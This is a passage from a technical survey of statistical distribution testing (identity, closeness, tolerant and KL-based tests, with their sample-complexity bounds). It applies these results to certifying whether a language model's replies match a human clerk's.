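Suppose one source chooses evenly among a million replies, while another chooses evenly among only half of them, and the tester does not know which half. The TV between them is ½. The tester learns nothing from a single reply but can use how often pairs of replies match. Two replies from the first source match with probability one in a million, and two from the second with probability one in 500,000. A sample of 10,000 replies contains about 50 million pairs, so the tester should find about 50 matches from the first source and about 100 from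 the second. These counts typically vary by only 7 to 10, so the tester can easily tell the sources apart. Yet at least 99% of the million replies have never appeared, and the tester knows almost nothing about the probability of any particular one.

This works because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so coincidences start to appear at around √N samples, as in the birthday problem. Canonne explains that with far fewer samples, both sources almost always produce lists with no repeated replies, and no method can tell which source a list came from.

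Detecting smaller differences takes more samples. Suppose N outcomes are split into pairs, and a coin toss decides which outcome in each pair has probability (1 + 2ε)/N and which has (1 − 2ε)/N. The TV from the even distribution is ε, but the probability that two samples coincide rises only from 1/N to (1 + 4ε²)/N. Among m samples, this adds about 2m²ε²/N coincidences, while the total varies randomly by about m/√(2N). The extra coincidences can be distinguished from this random variation once m reaches the order of √N/ε².

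Canonne's survey traces how researchers established this number of samples. Goldreich and Ron first analysed testing by counting coincidences, but their method needed √N/ε⁴ samples. Paninski counted the outcomes that appear exactly once and reduced the number to √N/ε², provided that ε was not much smaller than N^(−1/4). Later work removed that condition. Paninski also proved that no tester can use fewer samples on the coin-toss distributions above, so √N/ε² is the number needed to test whether a distribution is even.

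### Identity testing: when one distribution is known

Human behaviour is not evenly distributed across outcomes. Most coincidences in the clerk's replies would come from "ask for the invoice", and the random variation in those would hide any signal from rarer replies. An early solution by Batu and others grouped outcomes that have similar probabilities under the known distribution, so that this distribution is nearly even within each group. It needed on the order of √N log N/ε⁶ samples. Valiant and Valiant later reduced the number of samples for identity testing to the order of √N/ε², so testing against any known distribution takes no more samples, up to a constant factor, than testing against an even one.

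*A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2016) gives a very short proof. The tester divides each outcome into cells. An outcome with known probability q gets Nq cells, rounded down, plus one more. In the clerk's case, the known distribution is the model's and N is 4. The model asks for the invoice 55% of the time, and 4 × 0.55 = 2.2, so that reply gets three cells. Passing the email to a manager gets two, and the other replies get one each.

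Whenever either source produces a reply, the tester puts it into one of that reply's cells at random. Both sources use the same cells, so the TV between them does not change. There are at most 2N cells, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/N, so counting coincidences works about as well as it does for a uniform distribution.

### Closeness testing: when both are unknown

A tester who has only samples from the model does not know in advance which outcomes are frequent. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010; first version 2000) gave the first closeness test that needs fewer than N samples. The test compares coincidences within each sample with those between the two samples. If the sources have the same distribution, two replies from different sources coincide as often as two replies from the same source. If not, coincidences within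 the samples are more common, and the excess estimates Σ(P(x) − Q(x))².

This is the squared MMD with the strict kernel, which can be tiny even when the TV is large. Batu and colleagues therefore treat frequent and rare outcomes separately. Their tester compares counts directly for outcomes with probability above about (ε/N)^(2/3) and counts coincidences for the rest. It needs on the order of N^(2/3) log N/ε^(8/3) samples.

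Valiant then proved that the factor N^(2/3) was unavoidable, but the right dependence on ε was still unknown. Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, settled it. Up to a constant factor, closeness testing costs

max(N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √N/ε²)

samples from each source, and no tester can do better.

### How the test of Chan and colleagues works

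Let X be the number of times an outcome appears in the human sample and Y the number of times it appears in the model's. The test adds up one term for every outcome that appears at all:

Z = Σ ((X − Y)² − X − Y)/(X + Y).

An outcome that appears once in total contributes 0 to Z. One that appears twice contributes +1 if both appearances are in the same sample and −1 if there is one in each. Together, the outcomes that appear twice contribute the number of coincidences within samples minus the number between them. Dividing by X + Y prevents the most frequent outcomes from dominating the sum.

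To simplify the proof, Chan and colleagues draw the size of each sample from a Poisson distribution with mean m. This makes the counts of different outcomes independent and hardly changes the number of samples needed.

Suppose that the two distributions are equal and that some outcome appears j times across the two samples. Each appearance is equally likely to be in either sample, so X behaves like the number of heads in j fair coin tosses. The average of (X − Y)² is then j, and subtracting X + Y, which is also j, leaves an average of zero. This holds for every outcome and every j, so Z has mean zero whatever distribution the two sources share. A tester who knows neither distribution therefore still knows what mean to expect if they are equal.

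If the distributions differ, the coin is biased. The average contribution of an outcome that appears j times becomes

(j − 1)(P(x) − Q(x))²/(P(x) + Q(x))²,

which is never negative. Chan and colleagues average this over j and add up the outcomes, allowing for the case where the difference is spread as thinly as possible. They work in ℓ1 distance. For a TV distance of d, their result is

mean of Z ≥ 2m²d²/(2N + m).

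The test also requires a bound on the variance of Z. When the distributions are equal, the variance is at most the smaller of 2m and 2N. When they differ, it can exceed that bound by up to 10md.

The tester rejects the model if Z is above a threshold that Z rarely exceeds when the two distributions are equal. Chan and colleagues set this threshold at a constant times √m, which works when m is at most N. For larger samples, their variance bound allows a lower threshold, a constant times √N. Canonne presents a version of the test whose threshold is a fixed fraction of the lower bound on the mean of Z.

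The required sample size m follows from comparing the mean with the chance variation. If m is well below N, the mean at distance ε is at least about m²ε²/N and the variation is about √m, so m must be around N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). If m is well above N, the mean is about mε² and the variation is about √N, so m must be around √N/ε².

### Why fewer samples are not enough

To prove that no closeness test can use fewer samples, Chan and colleagues construct two distributions that differ only on rare outcomes. Both assign probability ε^(4/3)/N^(2/3) to each of the same frequent outcomes, which together account for 1 − ε of the total. Each distribution spreads the remaining ε over a separate set of N/4 rare outcomes, so the TV distance between them is ε.

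With N = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, there are about 194,000 frequent outcomes, each with probability 4.6 in a million. Each source also has 250,000 rare outcomes, each with probability 0.4 in a million. The tester has to distinguish this pair from two identical sources, which share the same rare outcomes.

When the sources differ, no rare outcome appears in both samples, and this is the only evidence of the difference. With 50,000 samples from each source, identical sources would produce about 100 coincidences among rare outcomes. But the frequent outcomes produce about 10,400 coincidences between the samples, and that number varies by about 120 by chance. The tester cannot exclude the frequent outcomes, because one that has appeared twice looks the same as a rare outcome that has appeared twice. With 215,000 samples from each source, about 1,860 coincidences are missing, against a chance variation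 of about 760, so the difference begins to show. The theorem also rules out every other method, including those that use more than this count.

Knowing one of the distributions makes this case easy. A tester who had the full list of the model's probabilities would reject the model as soon as the human produced one reply that the model never gives. Here the human gives such a reply 10% of the time, so 22 human replies would include at least one with 90% probability.

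### A million possible outcomes

The table gives the three costs for N = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors.

| ε | One distribution known | Both unknown | Learning the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11,000 | 50,000 | 11 million |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 215,000 | 100 million |
| 0.0316 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 billion |

At ε = 0.1, testing takes roughly twice as many samples when neither distribution is known as when one is. The ratio of the sample size for closeness testing to that for identity testing is N^(1/6) × ε^(2/3), which falls to 1 when ε = N^(−1/4), or 0.0316 in this example. Below that, the two sample sizes are the same. Detecting such a small difference takes more than N samples even when one distribution is known, and with that many samples the tester can already tell which outcomes are frequent.

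For text, closeness testing needs more samples than identity testing at any realistic ε. The two requirements meet only when ε falls to about N^(−1/4), which is about 10^(−32) for 100 steps with 20 options each. At ε = 0.1, identity testing needs about 10^67 samples and closeness testing about 10^88, both far more than anyone could collect.

The test needs several times the number of samples in the table before the bounds of Chan and colleagues give a guarantee, though it may do better in practice than the bounds suggest. At 215,000 samples from each source, the bounds guarantee a mean for Z of only about 420 when the TV is 0.1, while the standard deviation of Z could be as high as 656 even if the distributions were equal. With a million samples from each, the guaranteed mean is 6,667, and the standard deviation is at most 1,414 for equal distributions and 1,732 for a TV of 0.1. A threshold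 of 3,000 then keeps both error rates below 23%.

### Using many model samples to save human ones

The sample count for closeness testing assumes equal numbers of samples from the two sources, but a model can produce a million replies far more easily than people can. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a tester that takes advantage of this. It first draws k replies from the model and uses them to divide the outcomes into cells. Each outcome gets one cell, plus one more for each time it appeared. This splits frequent outcomes into many cells, which doesn't require knowing their probabilities. If k is at most N, the rest of the test takes about N/(√k × ε²) further samples from each source.

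If all samples cost the same, the best k is N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), which gives the closeness cost again. If model samples are nearly free, the tester can keep increasing k:

| Model samples used to form cells | Human samples (N = 1,000,000, ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 215,000 | 215,000 |
| 500,000 | 141,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 |

Once the tester has about N model samples, the number of human samples required falls to the number needed for identity testing, and more model samples do not reduce it further. Even a tester who knew the model's distribution completely would need √N/ε² human samples in the worst case.

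Bhattacharya and Valiant (2018) had already proved this trade-off in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, which dates from 2015, but only for an ℓ1 distance above N^(−1/12). For a million outcomes, that means a TV above 0.158, so their theorem does not cover the example in the table. Diakonikolas and Kane's proof has no such limit. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020) later proved matching upper and lower bounds for every N, ε and δ in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*.

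Bhattacharya and Valiant also tried their method on real language data, using small samples of the word pairs containing each of two words to judge whether the two had similar meanings. They report that their statistic performed well, but that a seemingly natural way to adjust it for samples of unequal size performed extremely poorly.

### Does a model that can score text count as known?

Nobody can write down all 10^130 probabilities of a model's outputs, but many language models can compute the probability of any given text. *Big Data on the Rise* (2015) calls this kind of access an evaluation oracle, which returns the probability of any outcome the tester names. A dual oracle also provides random samples. A developer who holds a model's weights can get both probabilities and samples.

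Looking up the model's probability for individual replies is enough to run the identity test of Diakonikolas and Kane. To place a reply in a cell, the tester needs to know only how many cells that reply has, which depends on N and the model's probability for the reply. The tester can therefore look up probabilities as replies arrive, from the human or from the model, without ever needing the full list. These lookups replace the million or so model samples that the tester would otherwise use to form cells. A model that can score text can be treated, for practical purposes, as a known distribution.

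The scores must describe the system that people will actually use. If a developer limits each choice to the 20 most likely tokens or makes the model's choices less random, the probabilities change, so the tester has to apply the same settings when scoring. If a text can be split into tokens in more than one way, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the splits, although software often computes only one.

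If the tester could look up probabilities under both distributions, testing equality would take about 1/ε queries, regardless of N, according to *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (2014). The tester draws replies from one source and compares each reply's probability under both. If the TV is at least ε, at least a fraction ε of the replies from that source are more probable there than under the other source, so a few multiples of 1/ε draws will almost certainly include one. A developer could use this to check that two copies of a model are the same. It does not help with human answers, because the tester cannot look up their probabilities.

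Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) instead treat the language model as the unknown distribution. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, they test whether a model's outputs match those of a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. A string's probability is found by multiplying the weights along each path the string can take between states, then adding the products. Engineers have established methods for proving properties of automata, so a match would let them reason about the model through the simpler machine.

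Texts also have no fixed maximum length, so N can be infinite. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) handles this by combining automata with a limit on string length and a stronger kind of query. It notes that very little research has addressed testing distributions over strings.

The approach of Agarwal and colleagues is far from practical use. Their construction covers only one-layer transformers and requires a table with a row for every string up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the two-token strings alone take up 2.5 billion rows.

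### The cost of more confidence

The costs so far allow each error a probability of 1/3, which is far too high for a certificate. Repeating the test, the standard remedy, multiplies the cost by a factor proportional to log(1/δ). Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a better test can do this more cheaply. The number of samples that closeness testing needs, up to a constant factor, is

N^(2/3) log^(1/3)(1/δ)/ε^(4/3) + (√N log^(1/2)(1/δ) + log(1/δ))/ε².

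For identity testing, the number of samples needed is given by only the second part of this formula. Reducing δ from 1/3 to one in a million multiplies log(1/δ) by 12.6, but it multiplies the term with N^(2/3) by only 2.3 and the term with √N by 3.5.

Their test draws two samples from each source. If X and X′ are an outcome's counts in the two human samples, and Y and Y′ its counts in the two model samples, the statistic is

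Z = Σ (|X − Y| + |X′ − Y′| − |X − X′| − |Y − Y′|).

The first two terms measure differences between the sources, and the last two measure chance differences within each source. If the distributions are equal, all four terms have the same average, so Z again has mean zero. Changing one sample can move Z only slightly, so Z would be very misleading only if many samples were unlucky at once, which is extremely improbable. Diakonikolas and colleagues believe the test of Chan and colleagues is equally good at high confidence, but say proving it seems difficult.

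Some tests with good confidence bounds give poor protection against false certification (passing distributions that are far apart), which is the worse of the two errors. Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman designed closeness tests with separate limits on the two errors, α for rejecting equal distributions and β for false certification. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that the number of samples these tests need grows as a power of 1/β. Kim and colleagues' sample bound includes a term proportional to 1/β², so making β ten times smaller multiplies that term by 100.

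A regulator might also want a second laboratory to reach the same verdict. An ordinary tester does not ensure this for a model whose distance is between 0 and ε, which may pass one run and fail the next. A replicable test gives the same verdict on two independent sets of samples with probability at least 1 − ρ, provided both runs use the same internal random choices. *Replicable Distribution Testing* (2025) proves that, up to logarithmic factors, replicable closeness testing needs at least

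N^(2/3)/(ε^(4/3) ρ^(2/3)) + √N/(ε² ρ) + 1/(ε² ρ²)

samples. For a million outcomes, ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of disagreement, the middle term alone is 10 million. Ensuring that the laboratories agree can therefore cost much more than making each verdict reliable for models that are either perfect or far off.

### Easier and harder distributions

All these costs are for the worst case. In identity testing, the worst case is a known distribution that is even over all N outcomes, and most models are far from even. Canonne describes a result by Valiant and Valiant that gives the cost for each known distribution Q separately. Up to constant factors, it is the larger of 1/ε and

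(Σ Q(x)^(2/3))^(3/2)/ε²,

where the sum leaves out the most probable outcome and a set of the least probable ones with a total probability of about ε/16. For an even distribution, this is about √N/ε². If Q gives all its probability to one outcome, nothing remains in the sum and the cost is 1/ε.

Suppose the probabilities of a million outcomes fall in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, roughly as word frequencies do. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 34,000 human samples, compared with 100,000 in the worst case. The reduction can be much larger for sequences. If a model takes 100 steps and at each one chooses between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, there are about 10^30 possible sequences. Identity testing over that many sequences at ε = 0.1 takes about 10^17 human samples in the worst case. For this model it takes about 30 billion, which is still far more than anyone could collect.

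A developer who can compute the probability Q(x) of each model output can estimate how many human answers the test needs before collecting any. Without the omissions, Σ Q(x)^(2/3) is the average of Q(x)^(−1/3) over samples from the model, so the developer can draw many samples, compute Q(x)^(−1/3) for each and take the average.

If both distributions are unknown, the tester cannot calculate the required number of samples in advance. Diakonikolas and Kane give a test that finds a suitable sample size as it runs. When one of the distributions is roughly uniform, the test needs about √N/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. When the outcomes fall into two groups, one with probabilities near 1/N and the other with some higher probability, the test needs the worst-case number of samples only if that higher probability is close to ε^(4/3)/N^(2/3). This is the probability of the frequent outcomes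 in the hard pair that Chan and colleagues constructed.

Diakonikolas and Kane did not prove that their test was the best possible for each distribution. Lam-Weil, Carpentier and Sriperumbudur (2019), in *Local minimax rates for closeness testing of discrete distributions*, found upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. The bounds depend on how many outcomes have probabilities of each size, but their test does not require these counts in advance. They conclude that closeness testing is substantially harder than identity testing for a wide range of distributions. Being able to score a model's outputs can therefore save human samples in many cases besides the worst case.

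## Theorems on approximate closeness: the cost of letting a good imitator pass

A tester built for exact equality can still certify a model that is not an exact match. If it provably rejects every distribution at distance ε or more with probability at least 1 − δ, then a pass, unlike an ordinary non-significant result, certifies that the model is within ε. But the guarantee of a pass covers only an exact match, so a developer with an excellent model may never get the certificate.

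A tolerant test starts by assuming that the distributions are close, and it limits both the chance of wrongly calling them far apart and the chance of missing a real difference. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) shows that swapping the two verdicts and the two limits turns it into an equivalence test. Theorems on how much data tolerant testing needs therefore apply to equivalence tests too, up to constant factors. Because those constants are usually unknown, Kania and colleagues suggest keeping the tolerant test's statistic and resetting its threshold to limit false certification.

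Suppose there are a million possible replies, and a tester runs the closeness test of Chan and colleagues on two million samples from each source. By their bounds, if the TV is 0.1, the test's statistic Z has a mean of at least 20,000 and a standard deviation of at most 2,000. By Chebyshev's inequality, Z then falls below 11,000 at most 5% of the time, and larger distances make this even less likely. A tester who certifies a TV below 0.1 whenever Z is below 11,000 will therefore wrongly certify a model at most 5% of the time. An exact match passes at least 98% of the time.

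Imperfect models have mixed fortunes. Suppose the human chooses evenly among the million replies:

| Model's error | TV | Average Z | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Every reply 10% too likely or too unlikely | 0.05 | 7,500 | Pass |
| One reply a percentage point too likely | 0.01 | 20,000 | Fail |
| Every reply 20% too likely or too unlikely | 0.10 | 30,000 | Fail |

The third model is five times closer to the human than the second, but it fails because all of its error is on one reply, which then turns up thousands of times. The certificate is valid whenever a model gets one, but a developer who doesn't know what kind of errors the model makes can't predict whether it will pass.

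Whether a good imitator passes also depends on the threshold. With 20 million samples from each source, the threshold that keeps false certification below 5% rises to about 340,000. A tester could instead reject whenever Z exceeds about 6,300, which is too large for two equal distributions. A model at a TV of 0.02 with evenly spread errors has an average Z of about 15,600, so it would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. The second rule has the same defect as Schuirmann's power approach, in which better data can make a good product fail.

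### The price of tolerance

A tolerant test removes this uncertainty by guaranteeing to pass every model within ε₁ of the human, whatever form the errors take. When ε₁ is a constant fraction of ε₂, such as half, Valiant and Valiant had shown that this takes about N/log N samples. That is barely fewer than the number of possible outputs, and far more than the √N needed for exact equality. Little was known about smaller tolerances until Canonne and colleagues worked out the cost for all ε₁ and ε₂, up to a factor of log N. Writing r for ε₁/ε₂², they showed that identity testing needs at least about

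√N/ε₂² + (N/log N) × max(r, r²)

samples, and that a tester can manage with

√N/ε₂² + N × max(r, r²).

For closeness testing, the first term becomes the larger of N^(2/3)/ε₂^(4/3) and √N/ε₂², and the rest is the same.

With N = 1,000,000 and ε₂ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the bounds for identity testing are:

| Must pass every model within ε₁ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
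| 0.001 | 107,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 172,000 | 1.1 million |
| 0.02 | 390,000 | 4.1 million |
| 0.05 | 1.9 million | 25 million |

In the last row, ε₁ is half of ε₂, and other methods achieve the lower figure up to a constant. Tolerance accounts for 1.8 million of those 1.9 million samples.

In the upper bound, allowing a tolerance ε₁ of up to about 0.001 adds no more samples than testing exact equality already requires. This holds as long as ε₁ is at most 1/√N, which is 0.001 here, and at most ε₂/N^(1/4), which is about 0.003. Earlier testers guaranteed this only for a tolerance of up to ε₂/√N, or 0.0001. The lower bound would allow up to about 0.012, so the exact limit is unknown. For text with 10^130 possible outputs, the proven limit is about 10^(−65), which is too small to be useful.

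Canonne and colleagues achieved the improvement by changing the statistic. Like Chan and colleagues, they add up squared differences between counts and divide each by a scaling factor, but they estimate the factor from a separate set of samples. When the samples outnumber the possible outcomes, the factor also grows with the gap between the two probabilities, so a few outcomes with large errors can't dominate the total. The test doesn't use ε₁, and the same test becomes more tolerant as the sample grows.

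Kania and colleagues found that the choice of statistic also matters in a simpler problem, with one noisy measurement of each of d numbers. For testing whether all the numbers are zero, the sum of the squared measurements works as well as the sum of their absolute values. But the sum of absolute values tolerates errors d^(1/4) times larger, or about 32 times larger when d is a million.

Surprisingly, the number of samples needed depends on ε₁/ε₂² rather than on ε₁/ε₂. Telling a distance of 0.005 from one of 0.01 takes a hundred times as many samples as telling 0.05 from 0.1, although the ratio is the same. A weaker certificate can require far fewer samples. If the tester must still pass every model within 0.05 but has to reject only those beyond 0.3, both bounds fall about fortyfold.

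Tolerance also removes most of the benefit of knowing the model's probabilities. For exact equality at ε = 0.1, closeness testing takes about twice as many samples as identity testing. For telling a distance of 0.05 from 0.1, the lower bounds are nearly the same, at 2.0 million samples for closeness testing and 1.9 million for identity testing.

A developer may instead have a fixed number of human answers and want to know what those answers can show. Kania and colleagues restate the result for this case. With 100 million answers and a million outcomes, the smallest gap between ε₁ and ε₂ that a tester can resolve is about 0.003, and raising the tolerance ε₁ from zero to about 0.0001 doesn't widen it. At higher tolerances, the gap grows with the square root of ε₁, reaching about 0.03 when ε₁ is 0.01. When ε₁ is 0.1, the gap is also about 0.1, and the tester might as well estimate the distance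 directly. These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

### Why tolerance is expensive

A good model with a few large errors can look like a bad model with many small ones. Suppose the model chooses evenly among a million replies, and consider two possible humans. The first gives each reply either 20% more often or 20% less often than the model does, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1. The second matches the model on three quarters of the replies and gives each of the rest either 40% more often or 40% less often, for a TV of 0.05. The tester should reject the model for the first human and pass it for the second.

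Counting coincidences doesn't separate these cases. The average squared error is 0.04 for both humans, so pairs of matching answers are equally common. Triples are too, because the positive and negative errors cancel. The counts first differ for groups of four matching answers. A million answers would contain about 51,700 of these for the first human and 51,900 for the second, but chance alone moves these numbers by more than 700.

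A tester can do better by looking for individual replies with large errors. A human at distance ε₁ from the model can look like one at distance ε₂ with evenly spread errors only if the relative errors are about ε₂²/ε₁, or 1/r, on the replies where human and model differ. Each reply appears about m/N times in m samples, with random variation of about √(m/N). If 1/r is less than 1, the errors stand out from this variation once m reaches about Nr². If 1/r is greater than 1, some replies are about 1/r times as common as the average, and they start to repeat noticeably once m reaches about Nr. These two sample sizes are the two terms in the upper bound.

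The proof of the lower bound must rule out every tester, including those that use fivefold or tenfold coincidences. Canonne and colleagues do this with moment matching, a method Wu and Yang pioneered. They start with two ways of drawing each reply's probability at random, both with an average of 1/N. The first almost always produces a distribution within about ε₁ of uniform, and the second almost always produces one at least about ε₂ away.

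The recipes also share their first L moments (the average probability, average square, average cube and so on), so the number of times a reply appears in the sample has nearly the same distribution under both. When L is around log N, the TV between these two distributions can be as small as 1/(20N) for each reply. Adding this up over N replies gives at most 1/20, so no tester can reliably tell which recipe produced the sample.

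It remains to find how far apart the recipes can be while sharing L moments, which is an optimisation problem. The solution of Canonne and colleagues implies that, up to a constant, ε₂² can be as large as

ε₁ × max(N/(mL), √(N/(mL))).

Setting L to log N and solving for m gives the two terms of the lower bound. The ratio ε₁/ε₂² appears because ε₂ grows only as the square root of ε₁. The bounds still differ by a factor of log N because the algorithm of Canonne and colleagues uses only the first two moments, while the lower bound allows for testers that use about log N moments.

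### Learning the whole distribution

The simplest tolerant test is to estimate the human distribution and measure the model's distance from the estimate. For a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, the rate of N/ε² gives 100 million samples, ignoring constants. Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, gives a short proof with an explicit constant. If the observed frequencies are more than ε from the true distribution in TV, there must be some set of outcomes whose observed frequency exceeds its true probability by more than ε. There are 2^N sets, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this for any one of them to e^(−2ε²m). Multiplying the two and requiring the result to be at most δ gives

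m = (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, this is about 35 million answers. Reducing δ to one in a million takes only about 460 more answers.

The tester can then use the same estimate for any number of models. By the triangle inequality, a model's TV from the human is at most its TV from the observed frequencies plus ε. The developer can publish this sum as an upper confidence limit. To pass every model within 0.05 and reject every model beyond 0.1, the tester would learn the distribution to within 0.025 and set the threshold at 0.075. By the same formula, this takes about 555 million answers.

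Better estimators reduce the number of samples needed by a logarithmic factor. *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) shows that the best estimator of the distance is about as accurate with n samples as the plain estimator is with n ln n, whether or not the tester knows one of the distributions. For a million outcomes the logarithm is about 14, so the reduction is useful, but it makes no practical difference for long texts.

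Repeating the test to reach a small failure probability δ can cancel the saving, because it multiplies the number of samples by a factor that grows with log(1/δ), which is also about 14 when δ is one in a million. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) gives a tolerant identity tester that needs about (N + log(1/δ))/(ε₂ − ε₁)² samples, so log(1/δ) is added to N instead of multiplying the whole sample count.

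Some distributions are easier to learn than an even one. Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing*, prove that if nearly all the probability lies on a small set of outcomes, the number of samples needed grows with the size of that set, and the tester doesn't have to know the set or its size in advance. If a clerk nearly always chose from the same 2,000 replies, the number of samples would depend on 2,000 and not on the million replies the clerk could send.

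Chakraborty and colleagues also bound the number of samples a tolerant test needs for properties that don't depend on the outcomes' names, such as being evenly distributed. If an exact test needs s samples, a tolerant one needs at most about s², up to logarithmic factors. Outcomes with probability below about 1/s² almost never repeat in s samples, so the exact test can't depend on their individual probabilities. A tolerant test therefore only has to estimate the probabilities of the more common outcomes, and there are at most about s² of those.

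Whether a model matches a particular human is a different kind of property, because it depends on which reply has which probability. For this case, Canonne and colleagues give a formula for the number of samples needed, which depends on the known distribution and adds three terms. The first is for testing exact equality, the second reflects how hard the distribution is to learn, and the third grows with the number of outcomes left after removing the rarest ones. For the model that makes 100 choices between options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, testing for an exact match at ε = 0.1 takes about 30 billion human samples. Telling a distance of 0.05 from 0.1 takes at least 10^17, ignoring logarithmic factors, because the last two terms are much larger than the first.

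### Being tolerant in a different distance

A tester can use one distance for accepting and another for rejecting. In *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright work out how many samples many of these combinations require. The following table is for testers that must reject when the total variation (TV) distance is at least ε.

| The tester must accept when | One distribution known | Both unknown |
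|---|---|---|
| The distributions are equal | √N/ε² | max(N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √N/ε²) |
| ℓ2 distance ≤ ε/√N | √N/ε² | max(N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √N/ε²) |
| Chi-squared divergence ≤ ε²/4 | √N/ε² | N/log N |
| KL divergence ≤ ε²/4 | N/log N | N/log N |
| Hellinger distance ≤ ε/(2√2) | N/log N | N/log N |
| TV ≤ ε/2 | N/log N | N/log N |

The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two distributions' probabilities. The N/log N entries treat ε as a constant, so they don't show how the number of samples needed grows as ε shrinks.

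If the tester must instead reject when the Hellinger distance is at least ε/√2, identity testing still takes √N/ε² samples, with or without chi-squared tolerance. Closeness testing needs more samples than it does for TV, even if the tester only has to accept distributions that are exactly equal. It takes the smaller of N^(3/4)/ε² and N^(2/3)/ε^(8/3) samples. For a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, that is about 3.2 million, compared with 215,000 for TV.

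Chi-squared tolerance is the most useful kind that doesn't raise the order of the number of samples needed. With ε = 0.1, it allows a divergence of up to 0.0025. A model meets this limit if the human's probability for every reply is within 5% of the model's. Such a model can be up to 0.025 from the human in TV, about 25 times the tolerance that could be set directly in TV with the same order of samples.

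This tolerance is free because a tester who knows the model can estimate the chi-squared divergence directly. If X is the number of times a reply appears among m human answers and Q is its probability under the model, then

Σ ((X − mQ)² − X)/(mQ)

has an average of m times the divergence. Replies with very small Q would make this sum erratic, so the tester leaves them out and checks separately whether the human gives them too often.

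A good model can still lose its guarantee because of rare replies. Suppose the human gives a certain reply once in 5,000 emails and the model gives it once in ten million. The TV is only 0.0002, but the chi-squared divergence is 0.4, which is 160 times the limit. The divergence is infinite if the model never gives the reply, which could happen if the developer restricts the model to the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

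The KL divergence in the 5,000-email example is about 0.0013, within the table's limit of 0.0025. KL tolerance would suit language models, since the usual training objective reduces the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. But a test with this tolerance needs about N/log N samples even when the tester knows the model. Daskalakis and colleagues found this surprising, because KL and chi-squared divergence are nearly proportional when distributions are very close.

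When both distributions are unknown, even a test with chi-squared tolerance needs many samples. If few samples were enough, they would also be enough for a test with Hellinger tolerance, which is impossible. To see why, suppose a tester has samples from P and Q. It can use them to create samples from two mixtures, one two-thirds P and one-third Q, the other the reverse. Neither mixture gives any outcome more than twice the probability that the other does, so if P and Q are close in Hellinger distance, the mixtures are close in chi-squared divergence. The TV distance between the mixtures is exactly a third of that between P and Q. Running a test with chi-squared tolerance on the mixtures would therefore test P and Q with Hellinger tolerance. This reduction doesn't work for identity testing because both mixtures contain the unknown distribution, so the tester wouldn't know either of them.

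### Why no finite sample can test for a large KL divergence

The table covers only testers that must reject when the TV distance is large. If the tester must instead reject whenever the KL divergence is large, no finite number of samples is enough, even if the model's distribution is known and the tester need only accept an exact match.

Daskalakis and colleagues prove this with two outcomes. Suppose the model never pays at once, and the clerk either never does or does once in a billion emails. The KL divergence from the clerk to the model is zero in the first case and infinite in the second. But in the second case, there is a 99.99% chance that 100,000 of the clerk's replies would include no immediate payment. Many billions of replies would reveal a rate of one in a billion, but the clerk's true rate could be one in a trillion or lower. The chi-squared divergence is never smaller than the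 KL divergence, so the same argument applies to it.

The argument works only if some outcome is extremely rare or impossible under the model. Daskalakis and colleagues note that if the model's distribution is uniform over N outcomes, about √N samples are enough to test for a large KL divergence. Each outcome then has probability 1/N, so a tiny change in the human's behaviour can't make the divergence large.

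For safety, the more worrying case is a model that sometimes pays at once when the clerk never would. The KL divergence from the model to the clerk is then infinite. Even if the tester knows that the model pays at once in one email in a billion, it takes billions of the clerk's replies to tell whether the clerk does so at the same rate or never. For any fixed sample size, there is a model that pays at once so rarely that the tester can do little better than guess.

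Learning the human distribution first doesn't remove the difficulty. Any reply that the human can give but the sample misses has an observed frequency of zero, so the KL divergence from the human distribution to the observed frequencies is infinite. Canonne points out that other estimates, such as adding a small constant to every count, keep the divergence finite. But the constant is only a guess about replies that nobody observed, and we still can't tell from the answers whether the clerk would ever pay at once.

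## Theorems for testers that can ask more than for random samples

The sample sizes so far assume that a tester can only collect whatever the source happens to produce. Much of that data is wasted, because a tester interested in rare replies also has to collect thousands of common ones. A tester who can steer the source needs far fewer answers, and with some kinds of access the number needed doesn't depend on N, the number of possible outputs.

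### Restricting the source to chosen outcomes

In conditional sampling, the tester names a set of outcomes and receives a random one from that set, drawn with the same relative probabilities as in the full distribution. Suppose the tester restricts both the clerk and the model to "refuse" and "pay at once". The clerk then pays at once 0.01/0.15 of the time, or 6.7%, and the model does so 0.04/0.18 of the time, or 22%. The restriction increases the difference between them from three percentage points to almost sixteen.

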